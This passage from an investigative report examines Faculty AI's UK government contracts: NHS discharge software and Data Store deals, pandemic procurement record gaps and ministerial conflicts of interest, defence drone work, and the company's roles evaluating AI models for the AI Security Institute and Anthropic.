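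Faculty now reports a far larger effect. *Optimising capacity and cutting costs with our AI model* reports that avoidable discharge delays fell by 32% in the year after the rollout, freeing about 85 beds. Over a year, that is about 31,000 bed days, which Faculty values at £400 each, or £12.5 million in total. It acknowledges that this is not a cash saving because the hospitals are not closing any beds.

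But 31,000 bed days is ten times what Faculty predicted in 2022. Either the software did much better than Faculty expected, or something else caused much of the fall. Faculty warns of other factors, including an emergency over unsafe concrete in August 2023.

*Transforming Urgent & Emergency Care* (2024), by the health board's internal auditors, NHS Wales Audit and Assurance Services, describes Frontier as one part of a wider programme that began in February 2023 and included daily ward meetings and an effort to cut wasted days. Delayed discharges had been falling since that month, but the figures cannot separate the software's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

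The auditors also found that staff were not keeping Frontier up to date. In March 2024 they visited 11 wards and checked the records of 55 patients. In 13 cases Frontier lacked the patient's discharge pathway, the category of support they would need on leaving. Many of its expected discharge dates did not match those on the ward whiteboards. The auditors gave the board's discharge management an overall rating of "limited assurance".

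The health board has since worked to correct the data, checking each ward's records and retraining staff where necessary, according to Audit Wales' *Discharge Planning Progress Update* (2025). In April 2025 the board still had 222 patients whose discharge was more than 48 hours late. About a quarter of those delays came from its own discharge planning, where software like Frontier can help most directly.

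Ma's claim about discharge rates has some support, since delays fell at a health board that used Faculty's software, but neither group of auditors measured how much Frontier reduced them. It is too strong to say that Faculty "addressed the bed-blocking crisis". According to the Times article, which Faculty reproduced on its website, the problem affected 13,697 hospital beds a day in England alone.

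### The fight over the contracts

The government announced the Data Store on 28 March 2020 and named the companies involved, but did not publish their contracts. On 3 April Foxglove, a legal campaign group focused on technology, asked for the details under the Freedom of Information Act. In May Foxglove and the news site openDemocracy together threatened to sue. The government replied that it was weighing the public interest in transparency against the companies' commercial interests. It released the contracts on 5 June, hours before openDemocracy was due to start court proceedings, according to openDemocracy's *Under pressure, UK government releases NHS COVID data deals with big tech*.

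The original terms gave Faculty, Palantir and other companies the intellectual property they created during the work, including databases. The companies could also train their models on the data and profit from those models, as described in Foxglove's *BREAKTHROUGH*. Faculty would not own patients' medical records, but a model trained on a whole country's health data can be valuable, and a company that owned one could sell it to other customers or back to the NHS.

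Government lawyers accepted that the original contracts had granted these rights, but said that an amendment to Faculty's contract had since solved the problem. Faculty and the government made the amendment after Foxglove's first request, which may have prompted it. Later in June the government told openDemocracy that Faculty would surrender all intellectual property to the NHS. Legal experts questioned how strong this protection was, according to openDemocracy's *Fresh concerns over privacy and profit in NHS COVID data deals*.

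The amendment does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether Faculty kept a licence to reuse its work or whether the new terms covered what it had built before the change.

According to Amazon, the project's success also attracted businesses that wanted Faculty's help with supply chains and logistics. Contractors normally keep the experience and reputation they gain from a project, even if they hand over all their code. Nothing in the public documents indicates that Faculty reused NHS data or code.

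### What Faculty's staff could see

NHS England says that Faculty had access only to pseudonymised, aggregate or anonymous data. A few NHS England staff handled the identifiable records and replaced names and other direct identifiers with codes before anyone else could use the records. Most users saw only totals, but one restricted dashboard displayed pseudonymised records of individual patients, according to NHS England's *Data Protection Impact Assessment*. Users could not extract data without specific approval.

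These are real safeguards, but pseudonymised data is not anonymous. Someone who knew what day a neighbour had entered a particular hospital might be able to find the neighbour's record from the date, age and diagnosis, and then read the rest. The government had originally told the public that all the data in the store was "anonymous". openDemocracy found that, after the information requests, the government removed that assurance from its announcement and promised only to comply with data protection law.

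In the impact assessment, officials decided against consulting patients because the work was too urgent. That was reasonable in March 2020 but harder to defend by July 2022, when NHS England was still collecting confidential patient information for the store. Foxglove and openDemocracy also asked whether officials had completed the assessment before awarding the contracts. The date field in the published copy is blank.

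The EWS may have needed very little of this sensitive data. Faculty lists its inputs as admissions, positive tests, helpline calls and movement trends, and a forecaster can use all of these as local totals. Meakin and colleagues made their forecasts from publicly available figures. The value of hospital forecasts is therefore a weak argument for letting contractors see individual records, and people who objected to the Data Store had little reason to object to the forecasts.

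## How other government contracts were awarded and what they bought

In November 2020 the National Audit Office (NAO), which independently audits UK government spending for Parliament, reported on how departments had bought goods and services early in the pandemic. By the end of July they had awarded more than 8,600 pandemic contracts worth £18 billion. The NAO looked closely at 20 of these, including three with Faculty. One was for NHSX, the NHS's technology unit, and the housing and business ministries had awarded the other two.

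Three out of 20 is a lot for a company of Faculty's size, but the sample was not random. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) covered contracts with apparent risks, many of which journalists or members of the public had questioned. The auditors did not assess whether any contract was good value, so their report is evidence about how officials chose Faculty but not about how well Faculty did the work.

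### Three contracts with gaps in the record

In two of the three cases, the National Audit Office found no record that officials had considered conflicts of interest. In the third, officials had not recorded why they chose Faculty. Digital Health's *Cabinet minister owned £90,000 shares in Faculty at time of NHSX contract* (2020) identifies this as the NHSX contract. NHSX had checked for conflicts and concluded there were none. Its officials told the auditors that the Department of Health and Social Care had awarded the contract and had given an assurance that it followed due process.

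All three were direct awards through G-Cloud, a government catalogue of approved technology suppliers, as UKAuthority's *Government awards £490m in Covid ICT contracts* reported. A department can pick a supplier from G-Cloud without publishing a tender, but it must document how it made the choice. Faculty usually describes its procurement as open, which is generous for these three contracts because other companies did not get to bid against it.

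The NHSX contract was worth £2.3 million and paid for work on the NHS COVID-19 Data Store from 1 April to 30 September 2020. An earlier NHSX contract with Faculty, worth £930,000, was for data analysis and the design of NHSX's AI Lab. Officials soon redirected that work to the Data Store too, so the two contracts are easy to confuse. Reports that NHSX paid Faculty a little over £1 million probably refer to the earlier contract, which comes to about £1.1 million with value added tax (VAT).

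Foxglove and openDemocracy forced the government to release the earlier contract in June 2020. The larger contract had already been running for two months by then. It did not appear on the government's contracts website until 4 September, so the public learned of it less than four weeks before it was due to end. Government guidance is to publish contracts within 90 days of an award.

The other two contracts, with the housing and business ministries, were much smaller. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *Government must get a grip on conflicts of interest in public procurement*, the NAO described all three contracts as data services, and they were worth £2.9 million in total. That leaves about £600,000 for the two smaller contracts combined.

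### Faculty's connections in government

The auditors found poor records for other suppliers too. The gaps in Faculty's files attracted more attention because the company had connections at the top of government.

Lord Agnew, a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, owned £90,000 of Faculty shares when the company got the £2.3 million contract. He had responsibilities for procurement across government and also oversaw the Government Digital Service, which approves departments' larger purchases of digital technology. Spotlight on Corruption pointed out in *Are conflicts of interest being managed properly in government during COVID-19?* that this service had awarded Faculty two contracts worth £185,000. Agnew had declared his shares, and he gave them up on 23 August 2020.

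Two advisers also had links to Faculty. Ben Warner, the brother of its chief executive, had moved from the company to Downing Street, and Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's adviser, had worked with it on the Vote Leave campaign. A Guardian article, reposted by Rainbow Radio Online as *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025), later reported that Cummings "gave government work to Faculty during the pandemic", but it does not identify the contracts or explain how he did it. The article disclosed that the Guardian's owner still had an indirect stake in Faculty, which would, if anything, give the paper a reason to go easy on the company.

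The auditors found no evidence that Agnew had been involved in awarding or managing the contracts, and noted that neither of his departments needed to review them. This clears him as far as the files show, but the finding is about ministers, and neither Cummings nor Ben Warner was one. An adviser can recommend a company in a meeting without it being recorded in a contract file.

NHSX's file contains no explanation of why it chose Faculty. There was a good, innocent reason to do so, because Faculty was already working there, knew the data and could start at once. An official could have recorded this in a paragraph. Without that record, nobody can show from the file that the connections made no difference, and Faculty remains under a suspicion it may not deserve.

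The National Audit Office also found that the codes of conduct explained how to manage a minister's interests within one department, but not when the minister had responsibilities across government, as Agnew did. Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, asked how NHSX could have found no potential conflict when Agnew's shareholding was on the public record. NHSX might have answered that he had no say over its contract. The group also learned from the Cabinet Office that the department had no central system for collecting and monitoring declarations of interest.

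The UK government replied the day after the report came out, in its *Statement on government procurement following this week’s NAO report*. It said "We completely reject this" about the claim that ministers had conflicts of interest. It stressed that the auditors had examined only 20 contracts, and said it regretted that some contracts had been published late because staff were busy buying protective equipment.

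Most of the statement is about protective equipment, where the government had a strong case for skipping a competition. Hospitals were running short, and even the fastest competition takes 25 days. The need for speed is also a fair reason for giving Faculty a data contract without a competition, but a poor one for failing to record why. On the housing contract, the government told Parliament only that the ministry had not needed to involve the Crown Commercial Service, the central purchasing agency, before awarding it (Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers).

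### What later contracts bought

The housing ministry (MHCLG) hired Faculty again in January 2026 for £4.5 million, more than the three pandemic contracts combined. The notice, Contracts Finder's *AI Pilot Services Partner* (2026), describes the purchase as "technical services that will support delivery of MHCLG AI Pilots". The work ran from 7 January to 6 July, by which time Faculty belonged to Accenture. At £750,000 a month, the contract should have produced something specific, but the notice does not name the pilots or set targets for them.

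The process looks better than in 2020. The ministry again bought through a framework, a list of approved suppliers, but this time it set a deadline for bids, 17 October 2025. It published the award within three weeks of the start date and attached a redacted copy of the contract. The notice does not give the number of bidders.

Far less is public about Faculty's work for the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In November 2024 the institute hired Faculty to survey how people use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for crime and "otherwise undesirable behaviour". Jolly (2025) reported in The Guardian, in *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*, that the institute expected the winner of the contract to be "a significant strategic collaborator" of the team that studies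 safeguards.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) is an order form that appears to be for this work. It is dated 20 December 2024 and covers three months, with an option for three more. It requires weekly progress reports, but the department blacked out the price and put the task description in a separate schedule.

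Under the form, the institute keeps the intellectual property in the results, and Faculty gets a permanent licence to reuse it, provided that Faculty gives notice and the institute has no reasonable objection. This protects the public much better than the first NHS terms, which let Faculty own what it created. The institute does not appear to have published the survey. It may have good reason, because a detailed account of which criminal uses are effective would also help criminals.

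In March 2025 an MP asked the technology department for the full text and value of its November 2024 contract with Faculty. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that the contract had begun in February 2024 and was worth £2,344,378, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Faculty* (2025). This was clearly a different contract, and the MP never got the value of the November one. Clark gave the same answer, word for word, to a question about whether the secretary of state had withdrawn from decisions about Faculty (Parallel Parliament's *Faculty* (2025)). Her answer showed that officials had run the procurement without ministers, five months before the election that brought the secretary of state to office.

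Clark did not name the February project either. Its date and value fit the Counter Disinformation Data Platform, software the department commissioned to look for foreign interference and deepfakes on social media. If Faculty was building that platform, the questions about the 2018 video tool apply to it too. Disinformation is much harder to define than Islamic State propaganda, so the public would need to know how the department labels it and how often the software flags ordinary political argument.

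Faculty also worked on a £3 million content store for education, which the government announced in 2024. The store was meant to collect curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised pupil work so that companies could build more accurate AI tools for teachers. This is sensible, since a general chatbot may know little about what a particular year group should learn. But any benefit to pupils depends on the tools that other companies make with the material, and no outside assessment of the store appears to be public.

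### Why the totals differ

Jolly reported in January 2025 that Faculty's government contracts were worth at least £26.6 million, based on official disclosures. Other counts go as high as £45 million. Colbert (2021), in *Revealed*, gave a figure of over £100 million for Faculty and Palantir combined.

Some of the difference is due to timing, since the 2026 housing contract alone would raise the lower total to £31.1 million. A total also leaves out contracts with redacted prices, such as the AI Security Institute's, and contracts that departments have not yet published. Including VAT can add as much as a fifth. Departments may also spend less than a contract's stated value, so a sum of contract values may exceed what Faculty received. These differences could plausibly account for the gap, but the £45 million figure is hard to use without a list of the contracts it includes.

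The lower total gives a rough idea of how much Faculty depended on government. Faculty had sales of £32 million in the year to March 2024 and lost £4.4 million. If the £26.6 million was spread over five years or more, it averaged at most about £5.3 million a year, or a sixth of that year's sales. Government was an important customer, but probably not its main source of income.

### Testing AI while selling it

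Faculty resells other companies' large language models, notably OpenAI's, and advises businesses and public bodies on using them. It does not develop its own. It also tests models for the AI Security Institute, and tested OpenAI's o1 model before release. In its 2026 catalogue for public bodies, Faculty offers both to put AI into their "core processes" and to verify that the AI they use is "trustworthy, safe, transparent and firmly under your control" (Faculty (2026)).

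Suppose Faculty's survey for the institute had found that one company's model was especially easy for criminals to misuse. If Faculty was also selling that model to hospitals, it would have lost business by reporting the finding honestly. Faculty could also have used the finding to sell a rival model before other consultancies knew about the problem.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, told Jolly that companies like Faculty "have questions to answer" about how they keep their advice to the institute unbiased and how they avoid exploiting what they learn there. Natalie Bennett, a Green member of the House of Lords, said that Faculty was acting as poacher and gamekeeper "at the same time".

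The government said that Faculty and its staff were "not conflicted through the development of their own model". This is an advantage over hiring OpenAI or Google to do the testing, but it does not address the concern about reselling. Faculty replied that governments and model developers trusted it because it had worked on AI safety for a decade, but its critics had not disputed its competence. The licence terms in the 2024 order form are a better answer to Sanchez-Graells's second concern because they let the institute refuse to let Faculty reuse its work, though Faculty's staff would still keep the knowledge they gained.

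Matt Clifford, who led the government's review of opportunities in AI, owned shares in Faculty, which raised the same problem as Agnew's shareholding had. A freedom of information request in September 2024 described Saul Klein, who also had a role in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as another shareholder. The department said in its *Response* (2024) that its top civil servant had agreed measures to manage Clifford's possible conflicts, and it released his terms of appointment, which set out the measures. It published his declaration of interests the same day. By February 2025 he had sold or given up his Faculty shares, according to the department's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024). The department handled this better than two of the three buyers did in 2020, since it at least had a written plan, though the public saw the plan only after someone asked.

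### Defence work

Faculty began considering defence work in 2019 and built up a team from 2021. By March 2025, about 70 of the company's roughly 400 people were on the team. Andrew van der Lem, who leads it, told Coulter that staff could opt out of military projects and that the number who might was "in the dozens" (*Faculty AI’s defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech*, 2025).

Faculty tried out AI on six projects for an early customer, the Ministry of Defence's Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre. In one, it worked out how often satellites needed to send information back to Earth, which greatly reduced the bandwidth they used. Coulter does not give a figure for the saving or describe the other five projects.

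The drone work drew more criticism. Hadean, a British company that makes simulation software, announced a partnership with Faculty that covered identifying subjects, tracking movement and "exploring autonomous swarming". Much of the partnership seems to be about testing. European Security and Defence said it aimed to make up for a shortage of real-world data and validate algorithms quickly. Jolly understood that the partnership did not include weapons targeting. But Faculty would not say whether it worked on drones that could use lethal force, citing confidentiality agreements. It said it had "rigorous ethical policies" and followed the Ministry of Defence's guidelines on AI.

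Confidentiality is normal in defence, and a company can reasonably decide that helping its country's armed forces is right. Van der Lem was relaxed about the Guardian article, saying that many people had "treated it as an advert". But Ma's condition that AI should support human decisions is much harder to meet with a swarm, which is designed so that nobody steers each drone, than with software that schedules satellite transmissions. Meeting it then depends on which decisions a person keeps, especially the decision to fire, and Faculty has not explained this in public.

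### Faculty as Anthropic's evaluator

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, chose Accenture to evaluate its AI from the inside, in work that Faculty will lead. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the tasks as evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, assessing whether they behave as intended, and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

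Embedded evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's", so they can watch a model during training and talk to the staff who build it. Outside testers usually see much less. But Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report problems. It is also paying for its own evaluation, though it said pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

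Accenture has another interest in the outcome because it sells services built on Claude. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic (2025)). A damning evaluation of Claude by Faculty could therefore hurt its parent company's sales. Faculty still has no model of its own, but that is a much weaker assurance of independence than it was when the AI Security Institute first hired the company.
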